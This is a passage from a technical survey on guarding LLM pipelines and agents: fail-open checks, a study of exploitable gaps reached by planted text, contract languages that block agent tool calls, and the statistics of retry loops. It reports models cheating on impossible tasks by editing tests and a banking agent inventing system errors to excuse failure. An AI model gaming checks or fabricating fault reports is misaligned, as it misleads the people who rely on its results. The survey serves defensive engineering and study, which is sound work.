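The last row is surprising. STORM's code catches errors and returns a polite refusal, so it fails closed when the model call crashes, but it fails open when the call succeeds and returns an unexpected reply.

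The stricter gate also makes mistakes, because it blocks a good topic when the model answers "Yes" without the full stop. A better gate would accept small variations in punctuation and capital letters, and treat any other reply as a missing verdict, which the program can resolve by sending another request or asking the user. It should not treat such a reply as a "No", because the model has not rejected the topic.

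### From 1,697 gaps to 38 working exploits

A gap in a contract may never cause harm, so Weng and colleagues checked by hand whether a bad reply could pass through each gap and reach a consumer that acts on it. The bad reply could result from text an attacker had planted in something the model reads, or from the model's own error.

| Stage | Number | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 1,697 | The code does not fully enforce an expected constraint |
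| Technically exploitable gaps | 290 | A bad reply can reach a consumer that acts on it |
| Gaps where the missing constraint matters | 114 | Enforcing it would break the path (48 gaps) or narrow it (66) |
| Mechanisms | 60 | Gaps with the same consumer and the same cause, grouped together |
| Triggered mechanisms | 38 | The bad value arose in a test and reached the consumer |
| Original exploit stopped by a code fix | 38 | The same attack or error no longer works |
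| Closed completely | 23 | No variant or neighbouring path remains |

The first step removes 83% of the gaps. In 716 of them, the fault arises before the model replies, for example when a program does not check its own input. Another 303 are harmless because a different check or a working validator stops the bad value. Weng and colleagues also excluded 132 gaps that could only cause a failed run or a lower-quality result. That makes sense in a security study, but it means the count of 290 omits some gaps that matter. If a model misreads an invoice for 1,250 euros as 1,520, the company overpays by 270 euros without any attack or unauthorised action.

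Of the 60 mechanisms, 22 could go wrong without an attacker. JARVIS, an assistant that chooses other AI models as tools, picked a tool in all five runs when its list of candidates was empty. The model invented names that happened to exist in the full catalogue. Codewhale, a coding agent, looks for a certain marker anywhere in a reply and runs the text that follows as Python. One reply declined a malicious request but mentioned the marker, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation.

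The trigger tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, for every system, regardless of which model the system normally uses. The researchers tried up to ten wordings for each mechanism, stopped at the first that worked and repeated it five times. This shows that a mechanism can trigger, but not how often it would in normal use. The 22 mechanisms that didn't trigger may still be unsafe. In 15 cases, the model or its hosting service declined to produce the bad value, so switching to another model could make the exploit work without any change to the code.

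The researchers wrote a patch of between 1 and 366 lines for each of the 38 mechanisms, and every patch stopped the exploit it was written for. In 35 cases, a variant of the exploit also failed. The 23 complete closures are more informative than the 38 out of 38 result, because in those cases the researchers found no other route to the same harm. Several of the other 15 need a judgement about meaning that a simple rule cannot make, and some depend on a sandbox (a closed-off area for running code) that is too weak. The researchers could run existing tests for 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all of them passed. There is less evidence that the other 19 patches broke nothing else.

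Still, many serious faults took little effort to remove. Fixes that depended on the model following a request were less reliable. Three fixes only added a label to the prompt marking outside text as untrusted. One label removed the problem and another made no difference. The comparison could not show whether the third worked, because the exploit failed even without the label.

### Why only one fail-open gap was on a harmful path

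The contribution of different kinds of gap to the 114 is uneven:

| Kind of gap | Gaps | Technically exploitable | Missing constraint matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| A check covers only some paths through the code | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| The program accepts content without checking its meaning | 253 | 81 | 20 |
| The program checks the format only in part | 249 | 72 | 11 |
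| The program fails open on an invalid reply | 146 | 23 | 1 |

Failing open caused the most memorable fault in the study, but the last column includes only one case of it. That case counts only in part, because handling the invalid reply correctly would have reduced the opportunity for harm but not removed it.

This is probably because harmful replies are usually well formed. If hidden text in an invoice causes the model to report a total of 9,000 euros, the record still parses and has all its fields, so a rule for empty or broken replies does not apply. For the attacks in this study, checking proposed actions against the list of permitted ones would have helped far more than rewriting error handlers.

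The study does not show that failing open is safe. The screening excluded defects that need a non-default setting, which probably ruled out Gemini CLI's policy check, even though the users who turn that check on are the ones who rely on it. The study starts from bad replies, so it leaves out most of what happens when a model service is down and no reply arrives. It also assumes that attackers cannot change a system's configuration, although the intruders who disabled the Duo login check did so. The screening also set aside cases where failing open causes a wrong result rather than a security breach.

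The invoice pipeline needs protection against both kinds of failure. If the vendor register is offline and the gate lets every record through, an ordinary misreading by the model can send money to the wrong company, even without an attacker. The screening might well have classified this case as lower quality. Closing the gate during the outage takes little code and delays some payments by a few hours. Checking that each payment matches an approved order takes more work, but it also protects the company when every system is running.

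## Contract languages that block or correct an agent's actions

Checking that a payment matches an approved order requires a contract that covers a whole sequence of tool calls, and researchers have designed several languages for writing such contracts. A rule from airline customer service shows how they differ: an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up that same reservation.

The rule is harder to enforce because both calls must refer to the same reservation. An agent that looks up reservation B and then cancels reservation A has called the tools in the right order but still broken the rule. A monitor therefore has to store the arguments of earlier calls as well as the tool names.

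### Four versions of the rule

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In a rule that requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it, the trigger is a call to the cancellation tool. The check is a small program that searches the agent's earlier actions and returns "true" if it finds no lookup with the same reservation number. The language has no way to express "before", so this program has to handle the ordering, which is the difficult part of the rule.

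Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, makes order part of the language. In its notation the rule would look like this:

Before(cancel(id = r₁), True, lookup(id = r₂), r₁ == r₂)

The rule requires every cancellation of r₁ to come after a lookup whose argument r₂ equals r₁. "True" means the rule applies to all cancellations. The rule can also include a condition on the lookup's output, for example that it was not an error.

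*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) separates contracts for single tools from policies for sequences of calls. The contract for a payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. One of the airline policies, almost identical to the reservation rule, requires that before every cancellation, an earlier call checked the same reservation and confirmed that none of its flights had departed. Policies can also trace data, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from the reservation record.

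ContrAgent, the framework of Xiao and colleagues, adds an assumption about the environment. The guarantee would be the reservation rule, and the assumption might be that the booking system returns valid records. The contract is active until its outcome is permanently settled. It fails if the agent permanently breaks the guarantee, and it becomes idle if the assumption permanently fails, because the agent then no longer has to meet the guarantee. To compare reservation numbers, ContrAgent can store a value from one call and check it against a value in a later call. However, if the contract stores only the latest lookup, the monitor will block an agent that looks up A, looks up B and then cancels A, even though that agent followed the rule.

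### What happens to a forbidden call

If the agent tries to cancel reservation A without looking it up first, AgentSpec offers four enforcement actions: end the task, ask the user, run a fixed action such as the missing lookup, or have the model reconsider its plan.

Agent-C intervenes while the model is still generating. Once the model has written a complete call, a solver tests whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can go back to the start of the tool's name, but with a hosted model it has to resend the whole prompt. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, going back wasted about 18 tokens per run, compared with 257 for resending the prompt, and the agent completed 42.1% of tasks instead of 36.5%. If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it inserts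 a harmless call that records an error, which the model reads before its next step.

ContrAgent blocks a call that violates a contract by default, but a contract can instead redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person. The agent receives a message identifying the contract and, where possible, the missing step. ContrAgent also removes the blocked call from its record. Otherwise, if a contract required a lookup before a cancellation, a blocked lookup would meet that requirement and the next cancellation would pass.

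Before any tool runs, Soteria has a model write a plan of states and transitions, with conditions on the branches. An automated verifier, Dafny, then checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. Dafny rejects it because no step checks whether any flight has already departed. The planner can retry up to eight times, and if no plan passes, Soteria uses the strongest partly verified one. Since an agent can also stray from a good plan, a monitor checks each call again during the run. If the monitor blocks a call, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan.

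### Checks before and after an action

Only a check before the call can prevent a wrong cancellation, but a check afterwards can protect the steps that follow. For example, if the cancellation tool returns no confirmation, the agent should not issue the refund yet. Soteria also compares each tool's result with its postcondition and aborts the run if they disagree, because the proof relied on the tool behaving as described. ContrAgent can withhold a bad result from the agent, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this does not undo what the tool has done.

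Some rules require a later action, such as a confirmation email after each cancellation. If the agent omits that action, a gate has nothing to block. ContrAgent reminds the agent of open obligations when the session ends. Soteria checks every successful path through the plan for the required step.

A check just before the action sometimes comes too late, as with the car two feet from the wall. ProbGuard, which Xiao and colleagues and He and colleagues discuss, learns a model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated risk of a future violation passes a threshold. This adds little to the reservation rule, because when the agent proposes the cancellation, the monitor can determine exactly whether it breaks the rule, and the agent can still do the lookup. Prediction is more useful when no good option remains by that point, for instance when an agent has cancelled a customer's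 old flight before finding out that the new one is full.

### Fewer violations and unfinished tasks

The table gives one test for each system. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, a model plays the customer, and a task counts as completed in these figures only if the agent broke no rule. In SOPBench, completion is measured on requests that the company's procedure permits, and safety on requests it forbids. DynaGuard and NeMo Guardrails are baselines in which a second model judges each action.

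| System and test | Safety | Completed tasks | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: SafeAgentBench, household robot | Hazardous tasks carried out fall from 0–79%, depending on the hazard, to 0% | Safe tasks fall from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1–3 ms per check |
| Agent-C: τ-bench retail, Qwen3-32B | Sessions without a violation rise from 37.7% to 100% (AgentSpec 84.1%, DynaGuard 77.1%) | Rise from 25.5% to 53.3% (AgentSpec 37.4%, DynaGuard 9.6%) | 44% more time per task, averaged over retail and airline |
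| Soteria: τ²-bench airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | Sessions without a violation rise from 82% to 100% (AgentSpec 86%, NeMo 82%) | Rise from 52% to 88% (AgentSpec 56%, NeMo 54%) | $0.80 per task instead of $0.32 |
| ContrAgent: SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct refusals rise from 32% to 98% (rules in the prompt 94%, model as judge 98%) | Change from 91% to 90% (rules in the prompt 64%, model as judge 24%) | 0.14 s on top of 1.96 s per task |

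The perfect scores of Agent-C and Soteria follow largely from their design, since the monitor blocks every call that would break an encoded rule. Completing tasks is a harder test, and Agent-C did not always complete the most. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, it completed 35.8%, while AgentSpec completed 38.7% with more violations. ContrAgent's clearest advantage is over instructions in the prompt. With a weaker Gemini model, safety fell to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

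To test AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, and the agent tried to run code for 422 of them. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, and the researchers then let 58 of those through as harmless. Most of the 89 unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault the request had asked for. In a separate test with a self-driving system, AgentSpec prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

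A monitor that blocked every call would be perfectly safe but useless. The model acting as judge in SOPBench came close, with 98% safety and 24% completion. He and colleagues warn that blocking can leave an agent stuck, particularly when its earlier actions cannot be reversed. An agent may also give up. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after being told its call was blocked, though it was free to do so.

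On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents, Soteria raised the share of tasks finished without a violation but lowered the share finished overall. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it finished 18.6%, all without violations.

He and colleagues credit the verified plan with helping blocked agents recover. On airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the safe completion rate with verified plans alone was 38%, with 22 violations. Adding the monitor raised the rate to 62%, with no violations. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test the monitor without a plan, so the plan's share of the improvement is unknown.

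### Contracts that allow for some failures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, starts from the premise that a language model will sometimes break a rule, and defines how often and for how long it may do so. A contract has four parts:

- Preconditions must hold before the agent starts.
- Invariants are conditions on the agent's state at every step, such as "no personal data in the output".
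- Governance rules are conditions on its actions, such as a spending limit. The reservation rule belongs here.
- Recovery assigns corrective actions to broken rules.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break soft rules for a while. The agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if each of the following has a probability of at least p over a session:

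- The agent never breaks a hard rule.
- Whenever the share of soft rules that it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With ten soft rules, p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to one, and it has to meet this condition throughout at least 95% of sessions. An agent can satisfy the condition while being out of tolerance 75% of the time, by repeating a cycle of three steps out of tolerance and one step within it. The reservation rule has to be hard because complying three steps later doesn't correct a wrong cancellation.

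Bhardwaj argues that recovery turns an exponential decline in compliance into a linear one. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the chance of a session without violations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that any stays unrepaired is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 37% covers only sessions without violations, while the other figure implies that at least 95% of sessions have either no violations or only repaired ones. With or without recovery, the agent breaks a rule once per session on average. The decline also remains exponential, though slower. The exact chance of having no unrepaired violations is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%, after 100 steps and 37% after 2,000.

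### The drift bound

Agents can also move away from their instructions gradually. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score D between 0 and 1, which combines the share of broken rules with the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and a reference mix. The model for its change over time is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. Drift and correction balance when α = γD, so D settles at an average of α/γ.

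With α = 0.02 per turn and γ = 0.1, an agent's average drift levels off at α/γ = 0.2. If the agent starts at zero, its average drift after t turns is 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)), which gives 0.09 after 6 turns and 0.14 after 12. Doubling γ halves the final level to 0.1.

α/γ is an average that individual sessions will exceed, although Bhardwaj calls it a bound. With σ = 0.03, the standard deviation is σ/√(2γ), or about 0.07, so a drift of 0.27 would not be unusual. The theorem's condition that γ exceed α adds little, since it only keeps the average below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

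The measurements do not fit the model especially well either. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169. Drift that is settling down should rise quickly at first and then level off. Bhardwaj did not compute a drift score for agents without a contract, so these sessions cannot show that contracts reduced drift.

### Four components at 95%

If four components each meet their contract 95% of the time and fail independently, all four do so about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Bhardwaj's formula for chains also includes the handoffs. Three handoffs that each work 98% of the time lower the total to about 77%.

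Components don't fail independently when they share a cause of failure, such as the same underlying model. Bhardwaj warns that the product is then too optimistic and gives a lower limit that holds for any kind of dependence. For these four components, ignoring handoffs, the limit is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%, reached when each component fails on a different 5% of cases. If all four fail on the same 5%, say on reservations with an unusual date format, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. A shared weakness therefore usually makes the product too low, as with the bad invoice scan that spoils two fields. The harm comes when one component is supposed to make up for another's failure, as with the two inertial units on Ariane 5.

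The 95% may itself be wrong, for example if someone measured a component on clean test cases while the one before it in the chain delivers records that are valid but odd.

Bhardwaj also lists conditions under which two agents' contracts can be chained. As in Hoare's rule for chaining steps, what the first agent delivers must satisfy the second agent's precondition. Bhardwaj usefully adds that this must still be true after the first agent recovers from an error. If it recovers by asking the customer for the reservation number again, the new number may not match the earlier lookup. Bhardwaj also requires that the second agent's rules must not forbid anything the first agent's rules allow, which is too strict. A chain in which only the first agent may read customer files would violate this condition, although withholding tools from agents that don't need them is good practice. Such a chain can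 still be safe, but the theorem does not cover it.

### What 1,980 sessions measured

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions in which language models acted as financial advisers. The main comparison covers 420 sessions of six turns with seven models. Bhardwaj counted 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session for agents under contract, depending on the model, and 0.00 to 0.30 for agents without one. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts reveal violations that go unnoticed when agents are unmonitored.

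The comparison with a test suite weakens this conclusion. Running a test suite on the old version of a program finds the old bugs, but when Bhardwaj replayed the unmonitored sessions through the same evaluator, it found only the 0.00 to 0.30 violations. Either the agents under contract behaved worse, or the evaluator treated the two groups differently.

The regularity of the figures suggests a problem with the measurement. For GPT-5.2, the reported mean and effect size are exactly what 28 sessions with six violations and two sessions with seven would produce. That is about one violation per turn, with little variation between sessions. A single rule that failed on nearly every turn would explain this, and those failures might come from how the evaluator scored the rule.

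The groups differed in more than monitoring, since only the agents under contract had the rules in their prompt. Under contract, Mistral Large 3's compliance with hard rules rose from 83.8% to 88.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 91.4% to 94.6%, while the other five models showed no significant change. Knowing the rules is a likelier cause of these gains than monitoring, because the monitor logged hard violations but did not correct them.

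For soft violations, the monitor sent the model a corrective prompt and used the new reply. In a further test with four models, Bhardwaj switched this recovery off. Soft compliance was the same to three decimal places with and without it for every model, so recovery made no measurable difference to compliance. Such a close match is surprising for separate sessions with random outputs. Bhardwaj's overall reliability score fell by about 0.2 without recovery, but recovery is one of the terms in that score.

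The reported overhead of less than 10 milliseconds per action leaves out the language model that judged each reply.

He and colleagues ran a better test, scoring agents with and without these contracts against the same rules. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share of airline tasks without a violation rose from 64% to 90%. With Gemini 3 Flash it fell from 58% to 54%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 58% to 52%. They were testing a competitor of their own system, so the results call for some caution. Still, the figures suggest that such contracts can improve some models' behaviour, whereas the soft violations in Bhardwaj's sessions mainly show that a monitor was present.

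### Who writes the rules, and what a wrong rule does

He and colleagues had a model draft the rules from each company's policy, then checked the drafts by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 rules. They still found missing and wrongly encoded rules while auditing their results. Soteria's zero violations therefore applies to the corrected rules, but a company that sets up such a system will start with uncorrected ones.

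Models can write usable rules on their own, but the results are mixed. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy. Its rules led to the same compliance and task completion as the ones the researchers wrote, though some of its checks were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, whose rules caught 87% of risky code. Some of its rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that tried to prevent spills by banning the household robot from pouring anything, including water for a houseplant.

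If a rule is too strict, it blocks the same legitimate action however often the agent retries, so the agent needs a way to reach a person. Wrong actions can pass a weak rule without any warning, and the reservation rule is too weak. A lookup satisfies it even if the result was an error, the record showed that the ticket could not be cancelled, or another agent has changed the booking since. Agent-C can query the booking's current state when the call is made, which helps in the last case, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

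The choice of rules also determines what a count of violations means. Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent to recorded τ²-bench sessions. Claude 3.7 had completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but every one of those tasks had a violation in at least one attempt. In 97% to 99% of its successful sessions, the model had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. That is much less serious than cancelling the wrong reservation, so a total that combines the two is of little use.

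Rules can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues test a library of contracts for rules that cannot all hold at once, but this test does not cover safeguards outside the library. Bhardwaj's contracts conflicted with one such safeguard, the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform. The contract text in the prompt contained words such as "prohibited", and the filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj softened the wording and chose a less restrictive filter.

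## Returning a rejected output to the model that produced it

Several of these systems let the model try again after a failed check. Retrying uses few resources and works well when the model usually succeeds at the task and has made a slip. But if the task is too hard for the model or has no correct answer, the model may keep trying until the check wrongly accepts an output.

### The steps of a retry loop

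For the invoice pipeline, the loop runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the invoice to the model and receives a record.
2. The gate checks the record. If every condition holds, the record goes to the matcher and the loop ends.
3. If a condition fails, the harness sends a new request with the invoice, the rejected record and an error message, such as "line items add up to 800.00, total is 880.00".
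4. The model returns a new record, and the gate checks all the conditions again, because a correction can break something that was right before.
5. If the last permitted attempt fails too, the harness stops and treats the case as a final failure.

The loop is safe here because extraction has no outside effects, whereas a repeated payment could pay the vendor twice.

Frameworks differ mainly in what they do when retries run out. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added two commands to DSPy, a framework for building pipelines from model calls. Both retry the model call with the rejected output and an error message in the prompt. If every retry fails, "Assert" halts the pipeline, while "Suggest" logs a warning and continues with the next step.

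Leoveanu-Condrei's contract layer also continues after the last failed attempt, so it lets a failed invoice record through unless the programmer writes code to withhold it. The layer accumulates error messages in its prompts to try to keep the model from alternating between two mistakes. It can also ask a model to repair an input that breaks a precondition, which is risky with half a PDF because the model might invent the missing half. Leoveanu-Condrei reports no measurements of how much the retries help.

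Singhvi and colleagues measured the effect of retries on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the model wrote quiz questions, retries raised the share of valid JSON from 37.6% to 98.8% and the share of valid questions from 30.5% to 70.5%. On questions that needed several searches, compliance with the rules for search queries rose from 66.2% to 88.0%, but correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%. When the model wrote tweets, the share without hashtags rose from 19.8% to 67.6%, but the share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and overall quality did not change. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the rules conflicted, so that fixing one violation caused another.

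### How many attempts, and what the error message should contain

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran five programming tools with up to ten repairs each, using three inexpensive models. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs. In one code-translation tool, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 32% on average and the second by 1.5%.

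Harder tasks can benefit from more attempts. *More with Less* (2026) describes a system that translates parallel programs between programming models. In the hardest direction, at most 12.5% of first drafts were correct, but nine rounds of repair raised success to between 58% and 79%, depending on the language model. However, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found some programming problems that none of the tested models solved, even after four repairs.

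The content of the error message can matter more than the number of attempts. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models plan moves in 50 text-adventure games, with at most four calls per game. The table shows how many games each model won.

| What the message contained | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 | 8 |
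| The rejected command and its position in the plan | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus the commands allowed at that point, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as a JSON record | 36 | 29 |

Almost all the improvement came from the list of allowed commands. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight produced no extra wins when the model saw only the original error.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) found a similar pattern when models translated English sentences into formal logic. Blind retries repaired 4.8% of the rejected translations, and retries with a diagnosis repaired 22.8%. Retries repaired 62.6% when the message included the closest translation that the check would accept.

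An error message can also omit the real problem. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examined 1,101 retry messages and found that 354 mentioned only a parsing error, although the content also broke the schema. The model could receive the schema error only on a later attempt. A harness should strip stray formatting before checking the record, then report every violation at once.

These results do not justify always including acceptable answers in the message. In the text adventures, the model had to win the game to succeed, and an allowed command could still be useless. In the logic task, the model could pass by copying the translation it had just seen. If the harness responded to an unknown vendor number with a list of registered vendors, the model would probably return one of them, but it might be the wrong one. It is safer to name the field, quote the rejected value and ask the model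 to read that part of the PDF again.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose a check passes 98% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. The more often the model produces good outputs, the more an approval can be trusted. The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts at an easy task, where 60% of attempts are good, and 1,000 at a hard one, where 5% are.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
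| Good outputs that pass | 600 × 0.98 = 588 | 50 × 0.98 = 49 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 400 × 0.10 = 40 | 950 × 0.10 = 95 |
| Bad share of accepted outputs | 40/628 = 6.4% | 95/144 = 66% |

According to *Odds Law* (2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is good by the ratio of the pass rate for good outputs to the pass rate for bad ones, here 0.98/0.10 = 9.8. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to 14.7:1 on the easy task, but on the hard task they start at 1:19 and reach only about 1:2.

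Now let the harness retry until an output passes or until it has made n attempts. Let p be the share of good attempts, s the pass rate for good outputs and f the pass rate for bad ones. Each attempt passes with probability a = ps + (1 − p)f. If attempts are independent, *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives the probability of delivering a bad output as

P(wrong) = ((1 − p)f / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

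The fraction at the front is the share of accepted outputs that are bad, and it does not depend on n. More attempts therefore make the loop more likely to deliver an output but do not make that output more reliable.

| Limit on attempts | Easy: good | Easy: bad | Easy: nothing | Hard: good | Hard: bad | Hard: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 4.0% | 37.2% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 85.6% |
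| 3 | 88.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 52.0% | 21.1% |
| 30 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 65.4% | 0.9% |

On the easy task, raising the limit from 3 to 30 attempts hardly changes the number of bad outputs, because the loop nearly always ends by the third attempt. On the hard task, the same change raises the chance of a bad output from about 25% to 65%. With a limit of 30, the loop delivers an output 99% of the time, and about two-thirds of those outputs are bad.

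### Why late successes deserve less trust

A pipeline usually can't tell in advance which tasks are hard, but each failed attempt is evidence. Take 100 invoices, of which 90 are easy and 10 are hard in the sense above. After three failures, fewer than 5 of the easy ones remain, along with more than 6 of the hard ones. An output that passes on the next attempt is therefore much more likely to be wrong than one that passed immediately:

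| Attempt on which the output passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is bad | 7.9% | 9.7% | 13.5% | 20.5% | 31.2% | 64.7% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether that program was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy problems dropped out early, leaving the harder ones.

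Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to judge mathematical solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions that took two attempts to pass, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models that judged the same kind of solutions found at most half as many errors in the last group, so a model is a poor replacement for the experts here.

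The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong record does four times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while fewer than one in five of the outputs it yields are bad. In the example, the harness should stop after three attempts. For the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found a best limit of five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a ratio of 12, even one attempt is not worthwhile in the example, because nearly 8% of outputs that pass the first time are bad.

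The harness should store the attempt number with each accepted record. Reviewers who can check only a sample should look mainly at records that took several attempts to pass.

### How feedback can weaken a check

The calculation assumes that every bad output has a 10% chance of passing. This is reasonable for independent attempts, but an error message reveals to the model what the check tests. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, warn that a check that is reliable on isolated outputs can accept more and more bad ones when the generator adapts to its verdicts.

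The effect of feedback depends on the message, as two invented cases show. In the first, feedback on the hard task raises the share of good attempts from 5% to 30%, and bad outputs still pass 10% of the time. The bad share of accepted outputs falls from 66% to 19%. In the second, feedback raises the share of good attempts only to 10%, and bad outputs now pass 40% of the time because the model has learned to make the figures agree. The bad share of accepted outputs rises to 79%. Feedback makes accepted outputs more reliable only if it increases the odds of a good attempt by a larger factor than it increases f, the share of bad outputs that pass.

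Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured both effects in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification. A model could then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the normal tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

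When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the normal tasks fell too. A pipeline can compromise by keeping one condition out of the retry loop. The invoice gate could send errors about currency and sums back to the model, and compare the total with the purchase order only after the loop ends. A record that failed this comparison would go to quarantine instead of back to the model.

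Hegazy and colleagues offer a statistical stopping rule based on earlier runs whose outputs have been labeled as actually correct or not. The rule keeps the expected share of bad outputs among the accepted ones below a chosen level, however the generator adapts within a run. This holds only if the new run resembles the earlier ones, so a company that changed the model or the error messages would have to collect new runs.

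### A banking agent that blamed its computer system

The models given impossible programming tasks faked success, but an agent that cannot meet its contract may also fake a reason for failing. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a study from J.P. Morgan, describes a GPT-4o banking agent that invented such a reason. The agent had to help with billing questions but could not open the billing data, and a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then added instructions one step at a time, and most of these instructions removed a way for the agent to respond without making something up.

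| Level | What the researchers added | Turns with an invented fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Nothing at level 0, then a threat of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at inventing excuses | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | A compliance countdown with alerts about violations | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and detection of any departure from the assigned role | 8 of 60, and 14 of 240 in long sessions |
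| 6 | A statement that the agent does not know the bank's policies | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | A ban on retracting earlier claims, with example excuses | 29 of 60, and 71 of 240 in long sessions |

At an eighth level, the customer challenged the agent's excuses with contrary evidence. Of the eight long sessions, each 60 turns, four tested level 5 and four tested level 7. The agent invented faults in six of them. In one, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module, but its instructions mentioned only a screen that was still loading.

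The zeros make the results at the lower levels look more reassuring than they are. In those 360 turns, the agent revealed data 62 times and dropped its role 26 times. Rodríguez and colleagues count these as honest exits, but the leaks would still be a problem for a bank.

Their comparison of the two levels also contains a slip. They report that level 7 produced 3.8 times as many invented turns per session as level 5, but they averaged over all four sessions at level 7 and only the three affected sessions at level 5. Across all sessions at both levels, the ratio is about 5.

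### How spontaneous the inventions were

Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour spontaneous. That is true of the details but doubtful for the strategy, because each level adds to the earlier ones, and by level 5 the agent already had permission to give plausible explanations and hints that it should invent excuses. At level 7 it also had examples and fragments of error messages, and it completed one fragment to "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout".

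Permission and hints were not enough by themselves, since the agent invented nothing at levels 2 and 3. The researchers did not test level 5 without the permission and hints. If the agent still invented faults in that test, the conflict between its rules would be enough to cause the behaviour. The study shows only that the conflict and the hints together can produce it in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers tested no other model and did not release their code or data.

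The incident that prompted the study is harder to interpret. In an earlier test, a user threatened that the agent's connection would "die", and the agent's next three replies were Python error messages. Rodríguez and colleagues say that no such errors existed in the system, but they publish no call logs, which would settle the question. The messages have the format that Tenacity, a common Python library for retrying failed calls, uses when its attempts run out. Rodríguez and colleagues also report that a content filter blocked some of the experimental prompts, and a blocked request could have caused a real error. However, the memory addresses in the messages contain the letter w, which is not a hexadecimal digit, so either the model made them up or someone altered the transcript.

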